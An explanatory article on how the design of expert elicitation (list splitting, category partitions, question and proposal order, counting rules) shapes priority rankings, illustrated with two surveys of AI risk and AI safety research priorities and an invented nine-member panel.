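# How the Way Panels Are Asked Shapes Their Priorities Among AI Risks

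## How a panel is asked for its priorities

Priority setting by expert panel is a way to decide what matters most when there is little direct evidence. An organiser, usually a research funder, government department or advisory body, gives specialists a list of risks, research topics or funding proposals, then turns their judgments into a ranking or shortlist. Health researchers do this often. *Reporting guideline for priority setting of health research (REPRISE)* identified 455 such studies in a literature search up to July 2019. The practice is newer in artificial intelligence (AI), but research groups have now asked expert panels which dangers of AI are most serious and which lines of safety research deserve funding.

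A panel's ranking depends partly on what the panellists think and partly on how the organiser asks them. Elicitation is the usual name for the whole procedure by which the organiser obtains and records their judgments.

### From a list to a cut-off

Somebody first draws up a list of items, each of which is one risk, one research direction or one proposal. The organiser then presents the items in some order, on a single page or one at a time, and asks a question about them. The form of the answer matters as much as the question's wording. Panellists may have to score every item on a scale, rank them all, or name only their top three. The organiser then combines the individual answers, for example by averaging them or counting votes. Finally, the organiser sets a cut-off, which may keep the top ten items, every item above a certain score, or every item that meets a consensus threshold, meaning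 a required level of agreement.

The study protocol *ACCORD guideline for reporting consensus-based methods in biomedical research and clinical practice* describes all of these steps in its plan for a checklist of what researchers should disclose when they use expert panels. A steering committee wrote the preliminary list. The panel was to vote on it electronically, with the items inside each section in a different random order for every voter. Panellists could agree or disagree, mildly or strongly, or abstain, and they could propose items of their own. After up to three rounds, an item needed the approval of at least 80% of voters, with at least 20 people responding.

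Although careful, the protocol is inconsistent about abstentions. One sentence counts them in the denominator, while another applies the 80% threshold only to panellists who are able to answer. Suppose that on a panel of 50, 38 vote for an item, 8 vote against it and 4 abstain. The item fails with 76% support if abstentions count, but passes with 83% if they don't.

Readers of a finished ranking rarely see such details. *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)*, the guideline that resulted from the exercise, opens by stating that research teams often report consensus methods poorly, even though these methods influence key decisions.

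### Two surveys of AI experts

The main examples from AI are two recent surveys. They asked different people different questions, and their designs differ at nearly every step.

The larger one is a Delphi study, a survey in several anonymous rounds in which experts see the group's earlier answers and may revise their own. The method dates from the early 1950s and the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Khodyakov (2023), in *Generating evidence using the Delphi method*, identifies its four defining features as anonymity, repeated rounds, feedback to participants and a statistical summary of the group's response. Anonymity and written feedback are meant to keep panellists from following the most senior or most confident member. Dalkey (1968) reported in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that, in RAND's own trials, a wide spread of opinions in the first round usually narrowed in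 each later one. This shows that panellists moved towards one another, but they may have done so because they learned something or because they saw where the majority stood.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries. Participants needed two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. The team invited 826 people, either directly or after a colleague nominated them, and one in five completed the survey. Others joined through a public form and professional networks, and the team acknowledges that these volunteers may worry more about AI than their peers.

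The experts judged 24 risks, from toxic content and fraud to AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones. The team took these from an existing MIT catalogue of AI risks. For each risk, an expert spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level seemed over the next five years. Twenty points on "catastrophic" meant a 20% chance of catastrophe. Each level had an anchor, a description of what counted as that level of harm. The anchors for catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths and financial losses of 100 billion dollars or more. Experts did this twice, once assuming that governments and organisations carry on as they are, and once assuming that they take pragmatic, cost-effective steps against the risks.

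Experts rated severity only for risks in fields they said they knew, so the number of raters ranges from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems whose workings nobody can explain. Comparing two severity scores therefore means comparing the answers of two overlapping groups of experts. In a separate question, all 272 experts saw all 24 risks and picked up to three that concerned them most, without ranking them. The two questions produced different priority lists.

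The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. In the second and third, the experts saw charts of the panel's ratings and their colleagues' anonymized reasons, and could change their answers. The form was pre-filled with their earlier ratings, which saves effort and also makes it easiest to leave an answer unchanged. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed every round.

The other survey comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) wanted to know which technical research a funder should back. They divided the field into 20 categories and 105 research areas, starting from a published review of open problems and revising the list after talking with about 15 experts. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 answered between December 2024 and March 2025.

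Respondents first ticked the categories that matched their expertise and then worked through the areas inside them, in random order. For each area they read a short description and said how far they agreed with two statements:

- **Importance:** solving the area's core problems and putting the solutions to use would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than 10 billion dollars in economic damage.
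- **Tractability:** about 10 million dollars of extra investment over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

The answers ran from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", which the authors turned into scores from 1 to 5. Respondents could also choose "don't know". They answered in a single round and received no feedback. For the final ranking, the authors averaged each set of scores and multiplied the two averages.

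The average respondent rated only 5.2 of the 105 areas. Some areas received two ratings or fewer, so the authors excluded them from the analysis. They asked readers to treat the results as directional.

### Why two rankings may differ

When two exercises put different items at the top, there are four possible explanations, and each calls for a different response.

Experts may really disagree, sometimes about facts and sometimes about values. Saeri and colleagues consider who is exposed to a given risk largely a factual question, so better evidence could in principle settle it. They consider who should bear responsibility for it largely a question of norms, which more data will not settle. They also separate real disagreement from an artificial kind, in which two experts differ only because they understood a definition differently. Feedback between rounds should remove the artificial kind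 but not the real one.

Random noise is another source of difference. Some scores would have been different if other, equally qualified people had answered, or if the same people had answered on another day. The effect is largest in small panels. If one of three raters gives an item a 5 when they could as easily have given it a 4, the average rises by a third of a point. With thirty raters, it rises by only a thirtieth of a point.

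The order of the items, the width of the categories or the wording of a scale can also push answers in one direction without anyone intending it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that small changes to the anchors of their scale could move a risk across the 10% line they use to compare probabilities of catastrophe. A larger panel does not correct this. If being listed first helps an item, and everyone sees the same item first, a thousand panellists will share the same bias. The planners of the ACCORD vote therefore wanted a new random order for each voter. Each voter may still favour the first item, but random ordering spreads that advantage across all the items, leaving noise that shrinks as the panel grows.

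Finally, panellists and organisers can deliberately manipulate the result. A panellist can vote strategically, choosing the answer they expect to lead to the best final result instead of the one that reflects their actual view, which would be a sincere vote. An organiser can choose the list, the order or the voting rule to help a particular option win. The published ranking may look the same whether an organiser rigged the order of the list or never thought about it. To tell the two cases apart, an outsider has to find out who chose the procedure and what they knew about the panel's opinions at the time.

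In a real survey, these four influences are mixed together. Neither AI survey can show how the same experts would have answered at the same moment under another procedure, and even the Delphi panel's two lists are responses to different questions. An invented panel can isolate the effect of the procedure.

### Nine panellists with fixed opinions

The vocabulary for describing how a panel is asked for its priorities comes from social choice theory, the study of how groups combine individual votes or judgments into collective ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* names two eighteenth-century Frenchmen, the Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, as the field's pioneers. They disagreed about what it means for a group to prefer something.

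A profile is the set of all the panellists' rankings, before anyone combines them. Condorcet looked for the pairwise winner, the item that beats every other item in one-to-one majority votes. The Borda count gives an item one point for every item a panellist ranks below it, then adds up the points across the panel. With four items, a panellist's first choice gets three points and the last choice gets none.

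The two ideas can pick different winners. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, 21 voters rank four candidates, here called W, X, Y and Z. W has the most first places, with eight. But Y beats W by 13 votes to 8, X by 11 to 10 and Z by 14 to 7, which makes Y the pairwise winner. The Borda count elects X, with 44 points to Y's 38, because X loses to Y by only one vote and beats Z by 21 to 0. The same 21 ballots thus give three candidates a respectable claim to win. Scholars still argue over whether Condorcet's or Borda's candidate should win.

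The invented panel has nine members, who must set priorities among four directions of AI safety research:

- **A, interpretability:** methods for understanding what goes on inside a model.
- **B, capability evaluations:** tests of whether a model can do dangerous things, such as helping with a cyberattack.
- **C, model security:** protection of a model against theft and tampering.
- **D, multi-agent safety:** work on the risks that arise when many AI systems interact.

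Their ballots are as follows.

| Panellists | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | C | D | B |
| 1 | A | D | C | B |
| 1 | A | B | C | D |
| 2 | D | B | C | A |
| 1 | C | B | A | D |
| 1 | B | C | D | A |
| 1 | B | D | C | A |

The panel is divided on interpretability, which four members put first and another four put last. Model security is much less divisive, as one member put it first and nobody put it last.

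In a one-to-one vote between A and B, the four members who put A first prefer A, and the other five prefer B. The remaining five pairings also end five to four, and the majorities form a cycle, so no option beats all the others. The Borda count barely separates the four. A gets twelve points from its four first places and one from the panellist who ranks it third, for a total of thirteen. D also has thirteen, and B and C each have fourteen.

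The ballots are closely split by design. If eight of the nine had put the same direction first, nearly any sensible procedure would choose it, and the example would show little. The ballots show how a procedure can affect a closely split panel, but they are not evidence of how often real panels split so closely or of what AI experts think about the four directions.

The nine rankings stay the same in every later example. Only the procedure changes, meaning the items on offer, the number of choices a panellist may name, or the order of the votes. Because the opinions are fixed and the answers contain no noise, a different winner can only result from how the organiser asks or how the panellists choose to use their votes.

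## Who writes the list and how finely it is divided

The nine panellists have fixed opinions, but the organiser still has to describe the options, and can list the same research direction as one item or as two. If each panellist names a single favourite, interpretability (A) wins with four votes, capability evaluations (B) and multi-agent safety (D) get two each, and model security (C) gets one.

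Another organiser might split interpretability into two items: A1, tracing the steps by which a model arrives at an answer, and A2, finding the concepts a model has learned. If two of A's four supporters prefer A1 and the other two prefer A2, interpretability no longer leads, even though the same four people still support it. A1, A2, B and D all tie on two votes, with C still on one.

### Clones and the counting rule

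A lost its lead because its votes were split between near-identical options, which social choice theorists call clones. But under the Borda count, a slightly worse clone can help an option by giving it one more item to rank above. The table shows the points when interpretability is one item, when the panel divides five to four between its two variants, and when all nine panellists prefer A1 to A2.

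| Item | A as one item | A1 and A2, panel divided 5 to 4 | A1 and A2, all prefer A1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, or A1 | 13 | 18 | 22 |
| A2 | – | 17 | 13 |
| B | 14 | 19 | 19 |
| C | 14 | 19 | 19 |
| D | 13 | 17 | 17 |

In the last column, A1 gains one point from each of the nine panellists because they all rank A2 directly below it. B and C gain only five points each, from the panellists who rank them above interpretability. A1 wins easily, although interpretability trailed B and C when it was a single item.

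One-to-one majority votes are not affected by this. Each panellist ranks A1 and A2 next to each other, so both variants beat D and lose to B and C by five votes to four, as A did. So an organiser who wanted to help or harm interpretability by dividing it would need to know how the votes will be counted.

When a survey averages separate scores for each item, dividing a theme into several items doesn't split its support, and it gives the theme more chances to rank near the top. In the survey of research priorities by O'Brien and colleagues, six of the ten highest-ranked areas concern better evaluation of dangerous capabilities. The list had separate entries for evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, of cyberattack skills, and of deception and related behaviour. With one broad entry, the theme could have taken only one place in the top ten. Its six places partly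 reflect how many entries the list gave it, though the experts may well have been right to value evaluations highly.

### How categories change the answers themselves

Vote splitting happens without anyone changing their mind. But categories can also change what people think, or at least what they report, because people tend to spread their answers over the categories they are shown. Psychologists call this partition dependence.

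Someone who knows nothing about next week's weather may give different answers to two questions that have the same correct answer. When asked for the probability that Sunday will be hotter than any other day, this person tends to think of two outcomes, yes or no, and leans towards one half. When asked for the probability that the hottest day will be Sunday, the same person tends to think of seven days and leans towards one seventh.

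Fox and Rottenstreich tested pairs of questions like these in 2003. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, described the original results and repeated four of the experiments. In the first, 49% of participants who received the many-outcome wording gave exactly the even-split answer, compared with 19% of those who received the yes-or-no wording. The effect appeared even when participants had some relevant information. In another experiment, they read an excerpt from a job applicant's letter of recommendation before estimating the applicant's chances. The median estimate was 40% with the yes-or-no wording and 23% with the many-outcome wording.

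Ding and Feldman found the effect among 603 American participants in most of the same scenarios, though it was weaker. They found no consistent support for it in one of the weather-type questions, or in the experiment where people chose between a safer and a riskier option instead of stating a probability. The evidence is therefore stronger for stated probabilities than for choices.

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, argue that the effect arises because people start by giving every listed possibility the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know. Their five studies found the bias both for separate events and for quantities that an analyst had divided into ranges. They also considered rival explanations, such as that listed events come to mind more easily, that people misread the categories, or that people guess what the researcher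 wants, but none could fully account for the results.

A simple formula shows what such a starting point does to the numbers. Clemen and Ulu's *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a judged probability as a weighted mix of a person's support for the event and an even split. With N categories and a weight w on the even split:

judged probability = (1 − w) × belief + w ÷ N

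Suppose a list has five categories and people give a one-quarter weight to an even split among them. Someone who believes an event has a 40% chance will report 35%, a minor distortion, but someone who believes it is impossible will report 5%.

This matters for the severity ratings in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, where an even split of the 100 points over the five levels of harm puts 20 on "catastrophic". Even assuming that governments and companies take sensible precautions, the panel gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe within five years. Experts who thought catastrophe impossible would also have given 5% if they leaned a quarter of the way towards an even split. The study can't separate this effect from real concern, because everybody saw the same five levels. The lowest estimates are the most exposed to it. Dividing "catastrophic" into two levels, for example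 above and below 100 million deaths, would raise the share that an even split gives to catastrophe from 20% to 33%.

### Dividing money

The effect is larger when people divide a budget, which is mostly what funders do. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, asked graduate students to distribute a university's financial aid across six ranges of family income. Xing, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories*, repeated the experiment with 121 people at Wesleyan University in the United States. Half saw a table with five ranges at or below $75,000 a year and one above it, while the others saw one range at or below that amount and five above.

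Splitting the money evenly over the six ranges would give the poorer families 83% of it in the first table and 17% in the second. Participants gave the poorer families more than that, but the two groups still differed widely, giving them 94.7% of the aid with the first table and 49.4% with the second. The original study had found 95.9% and 47.7%.

The choice of table affected allocations even when its ranges were plainly arbitrary. In a second experiment, Xing and colleagues showed 98 people both tables side by side, and each person used one or the other depending on whether the last digit of their student number was odd or even. The poorer families still received 93.0% under one table and 51.7% under the other. This counts against the explanation, explored by other researchers, that participants took the table as a hint about which distinctions the university considered important, which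 would make their behaviour more reasonable. The instructions also invited participants to put 0% or 100% in any range.

Fox and colleagues found something similar for hypothetical donations to one international charity fund and four local ones. When the list showed all five funds at the same level, the international fund received 21% of the money on average. When it grouped the four local funds under a "local" heading, the international fund received 55%. A funder that asks a panel to divide its budget would face the same problem if, say, the form listed governance research as one line and technical safety research as four.

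The effect does not appear everywhere. Fox and colleagues also reported that people choosing sweets from several bowls spread their choices over the bowls. Reichelson, Zax and colleagues (2018), in *Partition Dependence in Consumer Choice*, could not reproduce this in three experiments, although Li and Feldman later did. Reichelson and colleagues stressed that they were questioning only this experiment, not partition dependence in general. The financial aid result has held up much better, and allocating financial aid is much more like making a funding decision than choosing sweets is.

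### Whether expertise protects a panel

Expertise weakens the bias but does not remove it. Fox and Clemen found that the bias shrank as people knew more about the subject, but leading decision analysts, whose work includes eliciting probabilities from others, still showed it. Fox and colleagues also found weaker effects among people with relevant experience and among those with stronger preferences.

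In the mathematical model of judgment in *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, this pattern arises because people who know little have few mental samples to draw on as evidence. Their answers therefore stay closer to the even split they start from.

Xing and colleagues chose Wesleyan partly because they expected a weaker effect there. The university had dropped its need-blind admissions policy in 2013, and students had debated and demonstrated over it. Of the 120 participants who said whether they received financial aid, 71 did. Those 71 gave slightly more to poorer families, but the layout of the table affected them about as much as it affected the others.

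Professionals can show the effect within their own field too. Xing and colleagues describe a study in which doctors and other primary care providers read fictional cases and chose aggressive treatments less often when the form grouped those treatments together than when it listed them one by one. Ding and Feldman cite a hiring study in which people, including experienced human resources staff, chose candidates who varied more on whichever trait the organisers had used to group the applicants, such as gender, nationality or university.

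Asking for a range instead of a single figure does not solve the problem either, at least for non-experts. In both studies in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, people gave a lower and an upper probability, and their answers still depended on the categories.

The Delphi experts rated severity only in their own fields, which ought to reduce the bias, though it may not reduce it much. Saeri and colleagues observe that there is no historical record against which to check estimates for risks such as misaligned AI, dangerous capabilities and concentrated power. Experts can be familiar with the arguments about these risks without having seen how often they come true. The question about top concerns probably reduced the bias less, because experts could also choose risks outside their field.

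### Open questions and closed lists

An organiser could avoid imposing categories by asking an open question, so that panellists name the risks themselves. In survey experiments in 1987, the sociologists Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott compared open questions with lists by asking Americans about the most important problem facing the country. Some answered in their own words. Others chose from a short list of problems that people rarely mention unprompted, but could name something else. People who saw the list chose those problems far more often than the others mentioned them, and the option to name another problem did little to prevent this.

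This problem could affect any survey that relies on an "other" box to catch what its list leaves out. Decision analysts call a related error pruning bias. When someone removes branches from a fault tree, a diagram of the ways a system can fail, people move too little of the missing probability into the branch for all other causes.

Open questions also have a weakness, since they record only what comes to mind. An expert who has spent the week reading about cyberattacks will probably name cyberattacks. A list reminds people of risks they consider serious but would not have thought of unprompted, and a panel should be able to weigh those too. Schuman and Scott's list of rare problems was deliberately unrepresentative, so their result is not evidence that a carefully compiled list misleads people as badly.

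The AI surveys allowed some open answers, but only after showing respondents the list. O'Brien and colleagues asked at the end of each category which research areas were missing. The Delphi experts could explain their top concerns in writing, and some used the catalogue's terms. One expert expressed most concern about "risks 1.3, 3.2 and 4.2". Number 4.2 is weapons and cyberattacks, but the expert described phishing, cloned voices and impersonation, which the catalogue puts under fraud and scams, number 4.3. A vote for one category can therefore express a worry that belongs in another, though one comment is not enough to tell how often this happens.

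### The 24 risks of the Delphi study

The catalogue that Saeri and colleagues used comes from a team led by Peter Slattery, who was also a core researcher on the Delphi study. The team reviewed 74 frameworks containing 1,725 risks and sorted the risks into seven domains. The 24 risks are divided unevenly among these domains.

| Domain | Risks | Share of choices if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | 12.5% |
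| Privacy and security | 2 | 8.3% |
| Misinformation | 2 | 8.3% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | 12.5% |
| Human–computer interaction | 2 | 8.3% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6 | 25% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | 25% |

The last two domains, socioeconomic harm and system safety, contain half of the 24 risks, so they would have received half of all choices even if experts had spread their choices evenly over the list. If domain totals suggest that experts worry most about these two, that is therefore partly because more risks are listed under them.

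The experts still favored some risks over others. With three choices each, spread evenly across the list, 12.5% of them would have named any given risk, but 26.8% named weapons and cyberattacks. That risk and disinformation and influence, which 22.1% named, together received at least 16% of all choices, while an even spread would have given the whole misuse domain 12.5%. The way the list is divided can shift a result like this, but it did not create the experts' focus on misuse.

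Overlap between categories is harder to correct for. The list has one category for weapons and cyberattacks and another for dangerous capabilities, which 21.6% of experts named. Saeri and colleagues explain that the weapons category covers people deliberately using AI to cause harm, while dangerous capabilities covers the danger of the capabilities themselves, whether the harm comes from misuse, a system pursuing the wrong goals or an accident. They acknowledge that the two overlap in practice, and that an AI helping someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both.

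The share of experts who named dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, or both depends on how much the two groups overlapped. If everyone who chose dangerous capabilities also chose weapons and cyberattacks, the share is 26.8%. If nobody chose both, it is 48.4% (26.8 plus 21.6). If the two choices were unrelated, it would be about 43%. The combined concern could therefore be only a little ahead of concentrated power, at 23.5%, or be shared by almost half the panel.

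Which of these is closer to the truth depends on how experts handled an overlapping pair. Someone worried mainly about AI-assisted biological weapons could use two of their three choices on it, or pick whichever label fitted better. If most experts chose both labels, the published list counts the same people twice, but if most picked one, the vote is split, as it was when interpretability lost its lead. Saeri and colleagues have made their data public, so it should be possible to calculate how many experts chose both.

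The study's descriptions of the catalogue do not quite agree on whether its categories are mutually exclusive. Saeri and colleagues write in an appendix that they chose it partly because its designers meant the categories to be mutually exclusive, and they wanted experts to rate clearly distinct risks. In a footnote to the main text, they write that Slattery's team assigned each risk to its single most relevant category and did not treat the categories as mutually exclusive. That rule is adequate for filing documents, because every document ends up in one place. It works less well when panellists rate the categories, because they have to guess where the person doing the filing would have put a particular risk.

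### What the lists leave out

A list can include a risk whose harms the severity scale does not cover. One of the 24 risks is AI welfare, which concerns the treatment of AI systems that might be able to suffer or have interests of their own. In the Delphi study, 48 experts claimed expertise in it, but none of the ten areas of harm on the severity scale covered harm to AI systems. Experts were instructed to use the column for human and civil rights and adapt it where appropriate.

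Several experts commented that their ratings reflected confusion about this instruction, not their view of the risk. The questions about responsibility had a similar problem, because some experts were thinking of harm to AI systems and others of harm to people. Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their charts of severity, vulnerability and responsibility, published the data in an appendix, and warned readers not to take the low ratings as a judgment that the subject is unimportant. They think the scale probably undercounts harm to animals for the same reason. Their handling of AI welfare was honest, but readers of the main charts see 23 risks and have to read the notes to learn that there was a 24th.

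In the other survey, O'Brien and colleagues deliberately included only technical research on a model or its immediate surroundings, such as the computers it runs on, and left out governance, policy and the study of social factors. They had a sensible reason, which was to examine one type of intervention thoroughly and leave the others for later surveys. But it meant that respondents could not rate governance research. The Delphi panel, by contrast, put the chance of catastrophe from governance failure and from competition between developers at 14% to 17%, and gave governments, regulators and standards bodies a large share of the responsibility for reducing AI risks. A funder who used only O'Brien's survey to divide a whole AI safety budget would give governance nothing, regardless of what the experts thought of it.

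In O'Brien and colleagues' survey, the list also affected who was on the panel. The team mainly invited researchers whose papers it had cited as examples of the research areas on the list. Researchers whose speciality was not listed were therefore less likely to be invited, and so less likely to point out the omission. To counter this, the team consulted experts about the list beforehand, searched the literature for further names, and sent 45 additional invitations to researchers in thinly covered categories. It also admits that its choices about which items to keep may have introduced selection bias.

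### The case for a fixed list

Both teams had good reasons to write the categories in advance, and the alternatives have costs of their own.

The strongest reason is coverage. Slattery's team had gone through 74 frameworks, more than any panellist is likely to have in mind when answering a questionnaire. A risk widely discussed in the literature is therefore unlikely to be missing altogether, though one that the literature neglects is more likely to be. Coverage also depends on the questions. AI welfare, for example, was on the list, but the scale did not cover it.

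Answers to a fixed list are less comparable than they first appear. Every expert read the same labels and definitions, so their answers can be added together, and another team could repeat the survey in two years with the same items. But experts may still interpret the same label differently. Saeri and colleagues point out that "weapons and cyberattacks" covers both national programmes for autonomous weapons and individuals misusing ordinary AI tools. An expert thinking of the first and one thinking of the second may give very different ratings without disagreeing. One participant asked for an extra category for people who lose a loan or a job because of a biased system, although the study's category of affected stakeholders already included them. Open answers would be no easier to compare, since the researchers would have to sort them into categories afterwards and would face the same decisions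 about where one category ends and another begins.

The third reason is the panellists' time. For each risk, a Delphi expert gave 28 ratings, covering the vulnerability of seven types of actor and 14 economic sectors and the responsibility of the same seven actors. The expert also distributed 100 points twice. Experts claimed expertise in 8.4 of the 24 risks on average, so a typical participant had about 236 ratings and 17 distributions to complete in the first round. Dividing every risk in two would have roughly doubled this work. Saeri and colleagues accepted broad categories for that reason, and they suggest that later work should examine the risks within the most important categories.

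O'Brien and colleagues instead divided their list finely, into 105 areas. Their respondents supplied about 276 ratings, fewer than three per area. The same number of ratings spread over the survey's 20 broad categories would have come to almost 14 each. With so few ratings per area, some research directions on the list were left out of the ranking.

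## The order in which proposals are read and scored

The nine panellists in the invented example had fixed rankings from the start, so they would have given the same answers whatever order they read the four research directions in. Real panellists often form their opinions while they read. A reviewer with thirty proposals usually scores them one at a time, without choosing directly between any two, but each proposal can still affect the score of the next. When panellists vote between options, the order of the votes can decide the winner even if nobody's opinion changes.

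Survey researchers use the term question-order effect, or context effect, when earlier questions change the answers to later ones. A sequence effect is the influence of one decision on the next in panels that decide on one item at a time.

### Why an earlier item might matter

Suppose a reviewer has just given an excellent proposal 9 out of 10, and would give the next one a 6 if they read it on its own.

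A reviewer who has just given a strong proposal a 9 may find the next one disappointing by comparison and give it a 5, which is a contrast effect. After a poor proposal, the same text might get a 7. But reviewers may also want to be consistent. Someone who has just called twenty items essential may feel uneasy about calling the twenty-first unimportant. In that case, the 9 pulls the next score up.

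The gambler's fallacy is the belief that chance evens itself out over short runs, so that a coin is "due" to come up tails after several heads. A reviewer who thinks this way and has just read a strong proposal expects the next one to be weaker. The expectation matters little if the next proposal is plainly good or bad, but it may lower the score of a borderline one.

Reviewers may also work to an informal quota. If they feel that about ten proposals in thirty deserve money, each approval leaves fewer places for the rest. Reviewers who are new to a competition also don't yet know what an average proposal looks like. They start with a guess and correct it as they read, so they judge the opening proposals by a different standard from the later ones.

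Fatigue depends on how long the session has lasted, not on the previous item. A tired reviewer may fall back on the decision that takes the least effort, which for a funder or a court is often to say no. Fatigue may also make reviewers rely more on the other shortcuts.

### Section order in a Delphi survey

*Impact of question order on prioritisation of outcomes* (Brookes, Chalmers and colleagues, 2018) reports a randomised trial built into the first round of a Delphi survey. The survey was meant to produce a core outcome set, an agreed minimum list of results that every trial of a treatment should measure, in this case surgery for cancer of the oesophagus. It listed 30 clinical outcomes, such as survival, and 38 patient-reported outcomes about quality of life after leaving hospital. Participants rated the importance of each from 1 to 9, and 7 or more counted as "essential". Half received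 the patient-reported section first and half received it last. The order within each section was the same for everyone.

The participants included 116 patients. The median patient rated 66% of the patient-reported outcomes essential when they came first and 90% when they came last. For the clinical outcomes, the figure was 97% in either position. Patients who began with the clinical section had therefore just rated nearly everything essential, and they kept doing so, apparently to be consistent.

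The 71 health professionals, mostly surgeons, seemed to react in the opposite way. They rated 67% of clinical outcomes essential when these came first and 78% when they came after the patient-reported ones. The contrast may have made survival and complications look more important, but here the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.36). The order also affected who answered. Of the professionals who received the patient-reported section first, 83% returned the form, against 65% of the others even after a reminder. Brookes and colleagues suggest that surgeons who first see pages about quality of life may feel compelled to reply that other things matter more. The two groups who replied may therefore have differed in more than the order of their forms.

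In the survey, an item went through to the next round if at least 70% of respondents rated it 7 to 9 and fewer than 15% rated it 1 to 3. When Brookes and colleagues applied this rule separately to the two versions of the form, the patients' two lists differed on 18 of the 68 items and the professionals' two lists on 20.

### How much disagreement chance would produce

Two small panels will disagree about some items even if they read them in the same order. Suppose exactly 70% of all such patients think an outcome is essential. To meet the 70% rule, it needs 42 supporters in the trial's group of 59 patients and 40 in its group of 57. The outcome will pass in each group about half the time, so the two groups will disagree about half the time. Disagreements become rarer the further an item's true support is from 70%. The table gives the probability of disagreement for these group sizes, using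 the 70% rule alone.

| True support for the item | Patients (59 and 57) | Professionals (40 and 31) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | under 1% | 2% |
| 60% | 12% | 24% |
| 70% | 50% | 49% |
| 80% | 6% | 11% |
| 90% | under 1% | under 1% |

The number of disagreements to expect from chance depends on how many items lie near the bar. If true support were spread evenly between 40% and 100%, chance would produce about 8 disagreements among the patients and 10 among the professionals, roughly half of what the trial found. If most items were close to 70%, chance could produce all of them. The count of 18 or 20 is therefore weak evidence of an order effect. Research funders face the same instability. Stafford reports in *Distributed Peer Review* that a second run of one funding selection would be very unlikely to pick the same winners, simply because different reviewers would get different proposals.

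If the disagreements were due to chance, they should favour each version of the form about equally often. Among the patients, 16 of the 18 disagreements concerned patient-reported outcomes, and in all 16 the item was kept only when that section came last. These 16 results aren't independent, because the same people rated every item and a few generous raters could have changed many results at once. A test that compares patients instead of items avoids this problem, and it also found an effect of order (p = 0.025). The order probably did affect the patients' ratings, though one trial with a p-value of that size can't establish how strongly.

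Among the professionals, 17 of the 20 disputed items were kept only by the group that saw the patient-reported section first. This could be due to a contrast effect, or that group may have happened to rate items more generously.

Brookes and colleagues cite an argument that people with moderate knowledge tend towards consistency, while experts tend towards contrast. That would matter for panels on AI risk, but the evidence from 71 professionals is too limited to rely on.

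### A research panel that decided one proposal at a time

Unlike people answering a Delphi survey alone, members of a funding panel discuss their cases and might correct each other's lapses. *The Sequence Effect in Panel Decisions* (Criscuolo, Dahlander and colleagues, 2021) examined this using decisions made from 2006 to 2008 at a large multinational professional service firm. Employees applied to a panel of five senior managers for modest sums. One employee asked for £48,000 to develop software that predicts how glazing behaves in a bomb blast.

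A secretary sent the panel a printed booklet of proposals a few days before each meeting. At the meeting, one member introduced a proposal, and the panel discussed it and reached a decision before moving to the next. The secretary sorted the booklet alphabetically by practice area (acoustics, bridges and so on). Within each area, the secretary sorted proposals by applicant surname or application number, in ascending or descending order, or shuffled them. The order therefore had nothing to do with quality, which makes the data unusually useful, but it varied only within practice areas.

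Criscuolo and colleagues analysed 588 decisions that the panel made over 16 meeting days. The panel rejected 29% of the proposals, funded 38% in full and funded the rest in part. If the panel had just funded a proposal, the next successful applicant's predicted share of the money they requested was 23% lower, or 55% lower late in a meeting.

"Late" here means one standard deviation beyond the average position, or about the 57th proposal of a meeting. The published coefficients imply that the penalty for following a funded proposal only began around the tenth proposal. Before that, following one seems, if anything, to have helped, although the evidence for this is statistically weak. A panel with fifteen proposals should therefore not expect a 55% effect.

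Criscuolo and colleagues checked whether such a pattern could easily arise by chance. They shuffled the proposals within each meeting 10,000 times and estimated the effect again each time. The real estimate was among the most negative 5% of the simulated ones. Their text and the note under their chart are inconsistent about whether this test concerned the amount of money awarded or only whether a proposal received any. The difference matters a little, because in their main analysis the effect on receiving any money was significant only at the 10% level.

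They also considered whether good and bad proposals happened to alternate in the booklet. Proposals that came after funded ones tended to be stronger, judging by the features that usually won funding, which would hide a sequence effect instead of creating one.

Discussion did not remove the effect, and the member who introduced a proposal may have helped spread it. The next proposal's share fell by 29% when its introducer had a heavy workload in that meeting. It fell by 36% when the introducer knew more about the subject than the rest of the panel, though the evidence for this is weaker. The others probably rely on a colleague who knows the field, and so take on that colleague's bias.

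### Telling the mechanisms apart

A lower score after an approval could come from contrast, the gambler's fallacy or a quota. In *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) explain how to tell these apart by looking at the last two decisions. The table shows how likely an approval is under each mechanism, compared with after two rejections.

| Last two decisions, older first | Gambler's fallacy | Contrast with the last item only | Quota |
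|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, rejected | slightly less likely | no change | less likely |
| Rejected, approved | less likely | less likely | less likely, by the same amount as in the row above |
| Approved, approved | least likely | less likely, by the same amount as in the row above | least likely |

Under a quota, only the number of approvals matters, so it makes no difference which of the two came last. The test can't separate every version of the theories, because if people compare an item with the previous two items instead of only the previous one, contrast and the gambler's fallacy lead to the same predictions.

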